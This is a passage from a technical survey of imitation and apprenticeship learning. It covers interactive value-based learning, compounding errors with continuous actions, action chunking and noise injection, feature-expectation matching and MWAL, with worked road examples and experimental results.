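4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, and keep the average of the K policies for step h.

The reason this works is an exact formula for the value gap:

J(π_E) − J(π_A) = Σ E[ Q_E(sₜ, expert's action) − Q_E(sₜ, apprentice's action) ]

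The sum is over steps, and sₜ is the state the apprentice reaches at step t. Q_E is unknown, so OVI makes the difference small for every function in a set of candidates, which must include Q_E. As in Forward, training one step at a time keeps the distribution of states fixed. Unlike AggreVaTe, OVI needs the expert only to name actions, not to estimate their value.

The number of questions grows with log |𝒬|, where 𝒬 is the set of candidate value functions, and does not depend on the number of possible expert policies. The guarantee requires on the order of H⁵Q⁴/ε⁴ questions, where H is the number of steps, Q (distinct from 𝒬) is the largest total reward, and ε is the tolerated value gap. For 100 steps, a largest reward of 1 and a gap of 0.1, that is 10¹⁴ questions before constants and logarithms. A variant that reuses the expert's answers lowers the order to H³Q²/ε², or 10⁸, but still needs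 far more practice runs. In the worst case, a human expert could not answer either number of questions.

If the expert is optimal, a set of candidate policies that contains the expert's can be replaced by a set of value functions that is no larger. Each policy becomes a function that gives the maximum value to every action the policy might take and zero to every other action. OVI still works with these substitute value functions, but it can fail with them if the expert is suboptimal. Suppose one action earns 1, another earns 0, and the expert takes the better one 90% of the time. Both actions get the maximum value, so the learner picks them equally often and earns 0.4 less per step than the expert.

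### Why recordings are not enough for value-based learners

Suppose two streets lead from a junction to the same destination, and the expert always takes the left-hand one. On the right-hand street, the driver must later choose between two turns, only one of which reaches the destination. The expert would know which turn to take, so Q_E gives both streets the same value. A learner that chooses actions by their value takes each street half the time. The recordings contain nothing about the right-hand street, so the learner has to guess the turn there, and it fails on a quarter of its trips, however many recordings it has. Asking the expert once which turn to take there would prevent these failures.

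*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* proves a result of this kind for a broad class of offline learners that derive their actions from candidate value functions. Behaviour cloning would have no trouble at the junction, because it would turn left, so the paper gives a second proof that covers every offline learner. This proof uses two-step tasks with many states and only two candidate value functions, and shows that the number of recordings must grow in proportion to the number of states. An offline learner can avoid this requirement if the expert is optimal and its recordings cover the states the learner will reach, but the paper does not present this as an easy condition to meet in practice.

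If the learner has less information than Q_E provides, the number of rounds it needs may grow with the number of states, even if it knows the reward exactly and can question the expert. This is because the reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them.

### Small networks with a larger teacher

The experiments used four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm, swinging up a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. The expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The learners also had two hidden layers, with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units each. Offline methods received 10 expert trajectories. Interactive methods had 10 rounds, and in each round the expert labelled one of the learner's trajectories. Each experiment ran with 50 random seeds.

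With 64 units per layer, behaviour cloning and DAgger did well in all four tasks. As the networks shrank, both got worse, while OVI stayed ahead and still performed well with two units per layer. SPOIL, an offline value-based method, generally declined faster than OVI. Value-based methods clearly beat policy-based ones on the pole and two-link arm tasks, while the two interactive methods, OVI and DAgger, did best on the pendulum and spacecraft tasks.

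These results fit the theory but don't test it directly. The OVI in the experiments used one policy for all steps and mixed the expert's trajectories with the learner's, whereas the theorem covers a separate policy for each step. Network width is also only a proxy for whether a network can represent Q_E, which nobody checked for the small networks.

In a separate artificial task with very many equally good policies, OVI matched the expert's return much sooner than DAgger. OVI's trajectories stayed as different from the expert's as at the start, while DAgger's gradually became more similar. So a student much smaller than its teacher may benefit from interacting with the expert, provided it uses the answers to learn values. For a student as large as the teacher, 10 recordings were usually enough in the two easier tasks.

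### When tiny errors grow exponentially

With continuous actions, the trouble starts even if the expert is simple. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study systems with a state xₜ, a control uₜ and a next state f(xₜ, uₜ). The expert is deterministic, and both its policy and the dynamics are smooth. The system is also exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance fades by at least a fixed rate. For two runs with different starting states and controls, the distance between their states satisfies

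|xₜ − xₜ′| ≤ C · ρᵗ⁻¹ · |x₁ − x₁′| + C · Σ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ · |uₖ − uₖ′|

where ρ is below 1 and the sum runs over the earlier steps k. This holds both with the expert at the controls and "open loop", when the controls follow a fixed sequence and ignore the state.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even under these seemingly ideal conditions for imitation, there are tasks where the learner's error when it acts exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with H. Ross and Bagnell's bound for the finite-action setting grows only with the square of H.

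A machine that is stable on its own can still go wrong when someone controls it. Suppose a car's distance x from the middle of the lane halves at each step if nobody steers, and steering by u adds u to it. A driver who steers by −x takes the car from x to −0.5x, so the deviation shrinks. A second car has reversed steering, so steering by u subtracts u. The same driver takes this car from x to 1.5x, and after 50 steps the deviation is more than 600 million times its original size.

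Each car has an expert that suits it, but recordings of nearly perfect driving may not reveal which car the learner has. In this example, the learner could stay safe in either car by not steering at all. The actual proof also uses two systems, each with its own expert, but there a learner that does nothing fails to reproduce the expert's recorded actions. Any smooth policy that does reproduce them destabilises one of the two systems.

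The result covers behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning and every other algorithm that learns only from recordings, as long as the policy it returns is a smooth function of the current state, with or without noise of a fixed kind. It doesn't cover policies that change abruptly, that depend on more than the current state, or whose randomness varies strongly with the state, as it can in diffusion models. The result also assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics. A learner that knew them could avoid the problem, though perhaps not in a computationally efficient way.

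In a simulation of one of these hard systems, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted further and further from the expert. A diffusion policy did better, especially when it executed four or eight actions at a time. Random controls and no control at all both led to larger errors at first, but ended with smaller errors than every learned policy because their errors didn't accumulate.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without feedback, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary recordings can avoid exponential growth in error, whatever kind of policy it uses. The exception is when the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out, in which case plain cloning works.

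### Looking less often

Many robot-learning systems use action chunking, in which the policy observes the state, predicts several actions and carries them out before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this prevents errors from growing exponentially when the system is open-loop stable.

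The car with reversed steering illustrates why. The driver wrongly believes that steering by −x will take the car to −0.5x, and so plans to steer by +0.5x at the next step. If the driver carries out both actions without looking in between, the first takes the car to 1.5x and the second brings it to 0.75x − 0.5x = 0.25x. The deviation shrinks to a quarter of its size every two steps, although the driver still has the steering backwards. If the driver looked at every step, each correction would respond to the larger deviation left by the last one, and the deviation would grow by half each time. Looking less often allows the car's own stability to reduce the deviation.

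In the general result, the learner's error when it acts is at most a constant times its error on the expert's recordings, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The learned policy must also be stable in the learner's model of the system, though that model can be wrong, as the driver's is. Predicting many actions but executing only the first before looking again doesn't help.

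Zhang and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that hangs up a tool, using 100 expert trajectories and full information about the state. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions drastically raised the success rate. In such tasks, the policy usually commands positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them, which provides the stability chunking needs. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without this stability, chunking severely hurt performance. When a task has this stability, chunking requires no extra work from the expert and is worth trying before methods that need interaction.

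### Disturbing the expert on purpose

When the system is unstable open loop, the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's controls as the machine executes them, but record the action the expert intended. The expert then corrects the resulting deviations, which gives the learner examples of recovery. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served the same purpose.

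The main theorem assumes that the system is stable under the expert's control and that half of the trajectories are free of noise. If all of them had noise, the recordings would drift away from the expert's normal path, and some error would remain however much data the learner had. Under the theorem's conditions, the learner's error when it acts is at most of order T/σ² times its error on the recordings, where T is the length of the task and σ is the size of the noise. More noise is therefore better, up to a limit set by how smooth the system and the policies are. The noise can be equally strong in all control directions because it most strongly excites the deviations that grow fastest.

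On HalfCheetah, one round of noisy demonstrations did about as well as DAgger and DART, a method that repeatedly adapts the noise to the learner's errors. On a simulated humanoid, the single round worked reliably, while DAgger and DART sometimes fell short. Recording the noisy action instead of the one the expert intended caused performance to collapse.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation doesn't require questioning the expert repeatedly, though they leave open how much repeated questioning could still help. The expert does have to be present while the machine goes slightly off course, but only for one round of data collection, and never has to judge states that a partly trained learner has reached. Random noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots, and the theory assumes smoothness that some controllers lack.

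## Can matching average features replace copying actions?

Behaviour cloning, DAgger and the methods built on them learn from the action the expert takes in a given state. An apprentice can also learn from totals, such as how long the expert spends in each lane and how often it hits another car. If the reward depends only on these totals, an apprentice that matches them earns the same reward as the expert, even if it acts differently at particular moments. Abbeel and Ng built their 2004 algorithm on this idea. The algorithm requires known dynamics, but it needs recordings only of the expert's states, not its actions.

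### Feature expectations

A feature is a number between 0 and 1 that describes one aspect of a state, for example 1 if the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise. With k features, φ(s) is the list of their values in state s, and the weighted sum that Abbeel and Ng assume for the reward is

r(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The apprentice knows φ but not the weights w. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1.

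The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of the features, averaged over the policy's trajectories:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Because the weights are the same at every step, we can take them outside the sum, and the value of the policy becomes

J(π) = w · μ(π)

So the k numbers in μ(π) contain everything about the policy that affects its value. If the apprentice's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

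|J(π_E) − J(π_A)| = |w · (μ(π_E) − μ(π_A))| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π_A)‖ ≤ ε

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length, which is at most 1 for w. (Here ε is a distance, not a classification error.) The bound holds for every allowed w, so the apprentice doesn't need to find out which one is right. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents matching in these terms, as a practical substitute for recovering the true weights.

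If every state-action pair has its own feature, the feature expectations are the discounted occupancy measure, and the apprentice has to match the expert's visits to every pair. With fewer features, the apprentice has less to match. In the example of the car and the ditch, a single feature, whether the car is on the road, is enough. A learner that counts steps on the road in a simulator can see that the clone that swerves at glare stays on the road for 4.9 fewer steps than the expert.

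### Guessing rewards to find a matching policy

The number of deterministic policies is exponential in the number of states, so the apprentice can't compute the average features μ for every policy and pick the one closest to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm instead chooses a reward under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, finds the best policy for that reward, and repeats.

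The learner can also use a mixture of policies, which picks one policy at random at the start of each trip and follows it to the end. If the mixture picks π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its feature expectations are λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂), a point on the line segment between μ(π₁) and μ(π₂).

Their max-margin method works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
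2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin t.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Use a planner (any algorithm that solves a task with a known reward) to find the best policy for the reward w · φ.
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the problem that a support vector machine solves to find the widest gap between two groups of points. When the method stops, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert for every allowed w, but different weights may need different policies. Either a person inspects the list and picks one, or the learner computes the mixture whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's. This mixture needs at most k + 1 policies.

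The projection method is simpler because it replaces the optimisation in step 2 with a short geometric calculation. It keeps a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture. The guessed weights are μ(π_E) − μ̄, the vector from the mixture to the expert. After the planner finds the best policy for this reward, the method moves μ̄ along the line towards the new policy's feature expectations, stopping at the point nearest the expert. The fraction of the line it covers becomes the new policy's weight in the mixture. The method ends when μ̄ is within ε of μ(π_E).

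### Two roads to a town

Suppose two roads lead to a town, one along the coast and one through a valley, and each takes 10 steps. The first feature is 1 on the coast road, the second is 1 on the valley road, and there is no discounting. Always taking the coast road gives feature expectations of (10, 0), always taking the valley road gives (0, 10), and the expert averages (6, 4).

If the projection method starts with the valley road, the arrow from (0, 10) to (6, 4) is (6, −6), so the guessed reward points along (1, −1). This makes the coast good and the valley equally bad, and the best policy for it always takes the coast road. The line from (0, 10) to (10, 0) passes through (6, 4) six tenths of the way along, so the method mixes the two policies 60/40 in favour of the coast. The distance to the expert is now zero, so the method stops after one call to the planner.

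This mixture earns as much as the expert under any weights, but the guessed reward explains the expert's behaviour poorly. With 1 for each coast step and −1 for each valley step, the expert earns 2 on average, although it could earn 10 by always taking the coast road. An expert who averages (6, 4) is optimal only if w₁ = w₂, in which case both roads earn the same. An apprentice that optimised the guessed reward would always take the coast road. If the true reward were 1 for each valley step and 0 for each coast step, that apprentice would earn nothing, while the expert would average 4 per trip.

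### How many iterations and demonstrations

Let d be the current distance to the expert and D = √k/(1 − γ) the largest possible distance between two policies' feature expectations. Under the guessed reward, the planner's new policy does at least as well as the expert. From this, Abbeel and Ng derive that each iteration multiplies d² by at most D²/(D² + d²). They then replace d with ε, its smallest value before the method stops, and conclude that the number of iterations is at most of order

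k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε))

For k = 5, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, D² is 500 and their argument gives a limit of about 3,100 iterations. If we keep d in the formula, the inequality implies that 1/d² grows by at least 1/D² in each iteration, so after n iterations d² is at most D²/(n + 1), and 499 iterations are enough.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) removed the logarithm in another way. They showed that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, published in 1956 for minimising a convex function over a convex set, so its known convergence rates apply. They also tested a variant that can reduce the weight of poor policies added earlier, and it converged clearly faster on a 5 × 5 grid and in a driving simulator. The number of iterations this variant needs grows only with log(1/ε), but the rate depends on a geometric constant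 of the task, and they leave open how small that constant can be.

In practice the apprentice has to estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over m recordings. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value gap is at most ε if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, to each feature separately and then takes a union bound over the k features. With k = 5, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 5,300 trajectories are enough. The largest possible total reward here is 10, so ε = 1 allows a loss of 10% of that maximum.

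This bound doesn't depend on the number of states or candidate policies. The expert can therefore follow a rule of any complexity, whereas complex rules were the main difficulty for behaviour cloning. But the error of an average shrinks only like 1/√m, so reducing the loss from 10% to 1% takes a hundred times as many trajectories, or 530,000. For a deterministic expert among a million candidate policies, the bound of Foster and colleagues for log-loss cloning gives a 1% loss with 14,000 trajectories.

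With many features, the factor k greatly increases the number of trajectories the bound requires, but it may be avoidable. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), proved a sample bound without it for a related algorithm, and believed that their analysis also covers the projection method. With 64 features and the other numbers unchanged, Abbeel and Ng's bound is about 100,000 trajectories, while Syed and Schapire's is about 14,000, assuming exact planning. Syed and Schapire also pointed out that an apprentice that matches a bad expert performs almost as badly as the expert.

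An estimate of the expert's average features from recordings may be a point that no policy can reach. Zahavy and colleagues note that the projection method must then never move past the new policy's point, since that would give another policy a negative probability. With this restriction, the method converges to the reachable point nearest the estimate.

### A grid and a motorway

Abbeel and Ng first tested their algorithms on a 128 × 128 grid. An agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of its attempts produced a random move. The grid had 64 square regions, each with its own feature, and the reward depended only on the region. About one region in ten had a positive reward. The expert followed the optimal policy.

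The projection method converged slightly faster than the max-margin method. Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of expert trajectories and compared feature matching with three simple imitators. The first repeated the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region. One always took the expert's most common action there, and the other chose actions at random with the expert's frequencies. Feature matching came close to the expert's performance with only a few trajectories. The first imitator needed far more, and the other two never came close, because one rule per region is too crude.

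The test suited feature matching well. The features described the reward exactly, and the planner was given the dynamics. Abbeel and Ng also scored the best policy on the algorithm's list, which a user could identify only by knowing the true reward. The first imitator did not generalise from one cell to the next, whereas almost any trained classifier would.

The second experiment used a simulated motorway on which the apprentice's car was faster than all the others. It could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. The 15 features recorded the car's lane or off-road position and its distance to the nearest car in the same lane. One of the authors demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, and the algorithm ran for 30 iterations per style. The table gives shares of driving time for the demonstration and the learned policy, and the collision weight in the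 reward that produced that policy.

| Style | Colliding: demonstrated / learned | Middle lane: demonstrated / learned | Right lane: demonstrated / learned | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% / 0% | 20% / 23% | 60% / 60% | −0.08 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 12% / 13% | 47% / 32% | 47% / 58% | 0.23 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 71% / 74% | −0.11 |
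| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 29% / 27% | 0.11 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6% / 5% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.01 |

The learned policies reproduced every style recognisably, each from a single recording. For 15 features and a 10% loss, the theorem would require about 19,000 trajectories. The difference may be partly because a two-minute drive contains many similar encounters with other cars. The weights on collisions also make sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. But the experiment had no true reward, so it's impossible to tell whether the second driver lost any reward by spending 32% of the time in the middle lane instead of 47%. A person also chose each policy by inspecting the algorithm's output, so the automatic choice of a mixture was not tested.

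### A planner in every iteration

Every iteration solves a complete reinforcement learning problem and then computes the feature expectations of the result. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced this loop with a single linear program, whose unknowns are the entries of the apprentice's occupancy measure x(s, a). For each state s, the program requires that

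Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ · Σ x(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′)

where the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. In words, the agent can be in s only because it started there or because an earlier action led there. Any non-negative x that satisfies these equations belongs to some policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by Σₐ x(s, a). The value of each feature total is linear in x, so a standard solver can search all policies at once for one whose totals compare well with the expert's.

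On a 128 × 128 grid, the linear program took 80 seconds to find a policy whose value was at least 95% of the expert's. Syed and Schapire's 2007 algorithm, which also calls a planner repeatedly but needs fewer iterations than the projection method, took 308 seconds with its fastest planner. On a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 features, the linear program took 11 seconds and the 2007 algorithm took 1,402 seconds. But the linear program needs a variable for every state-action pair, so it can't be used for tasks where the state is a camera image.

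For larger tasks, the learner can improve its policy a little at a time instead of finding the best policy for each guessed reward. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) guess the reward as the projection method does, from the difference between the expert's feature expectations and the learner's. The learner then adjusts its policy slightly towards higher reward and recomputes the difference. To keep the computation small, it trains a network to predict the future feature totals from any state and action. On 10 simulated control tasks, with a single demonstration and no record of the expert's actions, the method's average score was 16% above its competitors'.

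### What the features leave out

The analysis so far assumes that the features capture the reward. If even the closest weighted sum of features differs from the true reward by up to e in some states, the apprentice can lose more than ε. In Syed and Schapire's analysis, the extra loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ), because the missing part of the reward can add e for the expert and subtract e for the apprentice at every step. With γ = 0.9, leaving out something worth 0.05 per step can add as much as 1 to the loss, which doubles the loss allowed in the example with five features.

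A badly chosen feature can make the guarantee useless. Suppose the only feature for the car beside the ditch is whether the wheel is straight. The expert's feature total is 100. An apprentice that swerves into the ditch at the first step and then holds the wheel straight has a feature total of 99, within 1 of the expert's, but loses all 100 units of reward.

Using a separate feature for every state and action would avoid this, but k would then grow with the number of states, and the sample bound would grow with k. Jain and colleagues let the learner construct its features from experience, using methods designed to distinguish many kinds of behaviour. They expect such features can express the expert's reward, but acknowledge that nobody can generally ensure this without privileged knowledge of the reward.

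Feature matching has also been competitive with copying in language models. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) had a model write several eight-token continuations of a text. They used a frozen copy of the model to extract features of each continuation from its internal layers, and trained the model to bring the average of these features closer to the features of the real continuation. After training on 100,000 programming problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 54.8% of test problems at the first attempt, compared with 48.3% for ordinary next-token training, which is behaviour cloning, and 53.5% for reinforcement learning with unit tests as the reward.

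Feature matching also gave a lower next-token loss on held-out text (0.21) than training that minimises this loss directly (0.29). This kind of matching is stricter than Abbeel and Ng's because the feature averages have to agree for each context, not just overall. If the features are rich enough, only the true distribution of continuations matches these averages. The model has to generate text throughout training, which slows each update, so Jelassi and colleagues recommend the method as a later stage after next-token training, where it supplements copying rather than replacing it.

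### Averages from a few recordings

In *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Boularias and Chaib-Draa got a result almost opposite to Abbeel and Ng's on a grid. They gave their learners only 10 recordings of 50 steps. The learners included the linear program of Syed and colleagues and Maximum Margin Planning, which looks for weights under which the expert beats other policies by a margin that grows with the number of differing actions. On a 16 × 16 grid with 64 features, the expert earned 0.528 per step. Using feature averages taken directly from the recordings, the linear program earned 0.026 and Maximum Margin Planning earned nothing. A classifier that copied the expert's most common action in the nearest recorded cells earned 0.520.

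The classifier did well because neighbouring cells on an open grid usually have the same best action. It did badly on a simulated racetrack, where neighbouring cells often have different best actions. The feature averages were inaccurate partly because 10 recordings covered few of the places the expert might go. The recordings also stopped after 50 steps, while the learners' totals continued indefinitely. Counting both over the same 50 steps would remove that part of the error.

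Boularias and Chaib-Draa use the known dynamics to fill in what the recordings lack. In recorded states, the learner assumes the expert always repeats its recorded action. In other states, it assumes the expert acts optimally under the current guess of the reward. It then calculates the resulting feature totals. With this change, Maximum Margin Planning reached 0.525 on the same grid. It was also nearly optimal on a racetrack with random starting positions, where direct averages had failed. The method relies on the expert being deterministic and nearly optimal. It also doubles the amount of planning and can find only a locally optimal solution.

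More data doesn't help if it shows the wrong mixture of states, as when a driving instructor demonstrates mostly difficult junctions. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a task with two states in which the data contains the expert's action once for each state. This is enough for a classifier to learn what the expert does in both states. But a learner that matches frequencies wrongly estimates that the expert spends equal time in each, and can prefer a policy that sometimes departs from the expert's actions.

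The same weakness appeared on a 40 × 40 grid. Frequency matching did very well when the data came from the expert's own trips. When a random walk chose the states and the expert only supplied the actions, it did not work well, and more data did not reliably help. For the same reason, DAgger's data suit a classifier but would distort the expert's averages. ROIL considers only policies that agree with the recorded actions and picks the one with the smallest worst-case loss.

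### The same average from different trips

On the two roads, an expert could average (6, 4) by taking the coast road on six trips out of ten, or by starting every trip on the coast road and crossing to the valley after six steps. The projection method returns the same 60/40 mixture in both cases, and in the second case none of the apprentice's trips resembles any of the expert's. If only coast steps earn reward, the second expert earns 6 on every trip, while the apprentice earns 10 on some trips and nothing on others.

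The method of Syed and colleagues can turn any mixture into a single policy with the same value, by averaging the occupancy measures and calculating the action probabilities from the result. This removes the random choice at the start but doesn't bring the trips closer to the expert's. Here the apprentice would choose at random at the fork instead. As *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, many policies can match the same averages, and maximum-entropy methods choose the most random one.

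The difference between the trips doesn't matter to a delivery service that cares only about its yearly total, but it does to a driver who wants to avoid bad days. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, point out that even a perfect match of the occupancy measure guarantees only the expert's average return, not its attitude to risk. They construct a three-step task in which the expert's actions depend on what happened earlier in the trip. Any policy that depends only on the current state and step has a return distribution at least 0.5 from the expert's in Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which returns must shift to turn one distribution into the other. They therefore let the apprentice's actions also depend on the reward it has collected so far. Their two main algorithms require the expert's reward as input, and the version for an unknown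 reward relies on a subroutine that they assume is available but do not provide.

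## When can the apprentice outperform the expert?

An apprentice that matches the expert's feature expectations earns almost the same reward as the expert, so if the expert drives badly, the apprentice will too. In 2007, Syed and Schapire concluded that an apprentice can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the expert and still be able to do better, if it knows in advance whether more of each feature is good or bad.

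### A game against the reward

As in Abbeel and Ng's setting, the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, but here the weights w must be non-negative and add up to 1. A harmful feature, such as hitting another car, must therefore be included with its sign reversed, for example as "no collision".

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game between two players. The apprentice picks a policy π, or a mixture of policies, and an adversary picks the weights. The apprentice's payoff is its lead over the expert, so the best lead it can guarantee is

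v = max over π of min over w of [ w · μ(π) − w · μ(π_E) ]

where μ(π) is again the list of feature expectations. The adversary stands for the apprentice's ignorance of the true weights. Its best choice is always to put all the weight on the feature where the apprentice's lead is smallest, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest entry. The game's value v is therefore the largest lead the apprentice can have on every feature at once.

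The value v is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v stays the same if the adversary moves first. The apprentice then knows the reward and can choose the best policy for it, which earns at least as much as the expert. So the apprentice can choose a mixture, without knowing the true reward, that does at least as well as the expert under every allowed reward.

### A third road to the town

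In the earlier example, the coast road gave feature expectations of (10, 0), the valley road gave (0, 10), and the expert averaged (6, 4). With only these two roads, v is zero, because each extra step on the coast means one fewer in the valley.

Now suppose that a third road follows the ridge between them, and that each of its 10 steps scores 0.8 on both features, for a total of (8, 8). An apprentice that always takes the ridge road leads the expert by 2 on the first feature and 4 on the second. It can guarantee more by taking the ridge road on 80% of trips and the coast road on 20%:

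0.8 · (8, 8) + 0.2 · (10, 0) = (8.4, 6.4)

This is 2.4 above the expert on both features, so it is 2.4 above the expert under every allowed weighting. No policy can guarantee a larger lead, because 2.4 is the largest lead possible when the weights are (0.8, 0.2). With those weights, the ridge and coast roads both earn 8, the valley road earns 2 and the expert earns 5.6.

The mixture that provides the guarantee can earn less than another policy. If both features matter equally, always taking the ridge road earns 8 per trip, while the mixture earns 7.4.

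### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The apprentice can't write the whole game down, because there are far too many policies. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL (Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning), avoids this by adapting a method that Yoav Freund and Schapire had developed for very large games:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations from the recordings. Choose a number of rounds T and set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), which is below 1.
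2. Give every feature a weight of 1.
3. Divide the weights by their sum to get w.
4. Use a planner to find the best policy for the reward w · φ.
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations, μ.
6. For each feature i, convert the policy's lead over the expert to a number between 0 and 1: gᵢ = ((1 − γ)(μᵢ − μᵢ(π_E)) + 2)/4.
7. Multiply the weight of feature i by β to the power gᵢ.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 until T rounds are complete, and return the mixture that picks each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

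Since β is below 1, the more the policy outperforms the expert on a feature, the more weight that feature loses. In the three-road example, the weights start out equal and the planner picks the ridge road. That road outperforms the expert by more on the valley feature than on the coast feature, so weight moves to the coast feature. Once the coast weight exceeds 0.8, the planner switches to the coast road. The coast road does worse than the expert on the valley feature, so weight moves back to that feature. Over many rounds, the planner picks the ridge road about four times as often as the coast road.

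The proof resembles the one for DAgger, except that here the adversary is the no-regret learner. In every round, the planner finds the best policy for the current weights, and its lead under those weights is at least v. Because the adversary's average regret vanishes, no fixed weights could have held the apprentice's average lead much lower. The mixture's lead is therefore close to v or better under any fixed weights, including the true ones. With enough recordings and rounds, the result is, with high probability,

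J(π_A) ≥ J(π_E) + v − ε

If the planning is exact and the features capture the reward, MWAL needs at most 40.5 · ln k/(ε(1 − γ))² rounds, where k is the number of features. This bound grows like ln k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound for the projection algorithm grows like k ln k. But MWAL's bound has a large constant. For five features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, it is about 6,500 rounds, compared with 499 from the sharper count for the projection algorithm. With 2,304 features, MWAL's bound is smaller, at about 31,000 rounds compared with 230,000.

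MWAL also works without an expert. Setting the expert's feature expectations to zero makes the apprentice maximise its lowest feature total. In the example, it would always take the ridge road, which guarantees 8.

### Learning from a bad driver

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL in a simulator with a three-lane motorway. The three features rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove as fast as possible and ignored collisions. The other drove slowly, tried to hit cars and left the road.

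| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection algorithm, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection algorithm, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

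The projection algorithm reproduced both experts, including their faults. MWAL outperformed both, but its results with the bad expert's demonstrations were the same as with no expert. Its improvement over the bad expert seems to have come entirely from the features, which already encoded that speed is good and that collisions and grass are bad.

### When a sign is wrong

In the three-road example, the apprentice leads the expert by 2.4 on each feature, so its lead in reward is 2.4 · (w₁ + w₂) for any weights. If coast steps are harmful, with weights of (−1, 0), the apprentice earns 2.4 less than the expert, and a larger lead in coast steps would increase that loss.

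Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negative when the sign of the feature's weight is uncertain. No policy can beat the expert on both, so even one such pair reduces v to zero. If every feature has a negated copy, the apprentice can only match the expert, as in the projection algorithm.

If only the coast feature is uncertain, the apprentice can still outperform the expert on the valley feature. Taking the ridge road on 75% of trips and the valley road on the rest gives (6, 8.5), which equals the expert's result on the coast feature and exceeds it by 4.5 on the valley feature. But the expert's own result, (6, 4), is also a solution to the game, because its smallest lead over the expert is also zero.

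The apprentice also needs to know the dynamics in places the expert may never have gone. Syed and Schapire sketch a version that estimates the dynamics from recordings of the expert and assumes that any rarely recorded action leads to a dead end, so this apprentice won't take the ridge road if the expert never does.

### One linear program, and how it breaks ties

The linear program of Syed and colleagues solves the same game in a single step. Besides the occupancy measure x(s, a), it has one more unknown, the guaranteed lead B. It maximises B subject to the earlier equations for x and one further constraint for each feature i:

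B ≤ Σ x(s, a) · φᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(π_E)

With exact estimates, the largest possible B is v, which is 2.4 for the three roads. The program was much faster than MWAL on grids, where the expert was optimal, but it did worse with suboptimal experts. In another driving test, each of three experts was optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. The table gives average values over 10,000 random choices of the true weights. (These weights can't have summed to 1, since no policy could then have averaged more than 6.7.)

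| The expert is optimal for | Expert | Linear program | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

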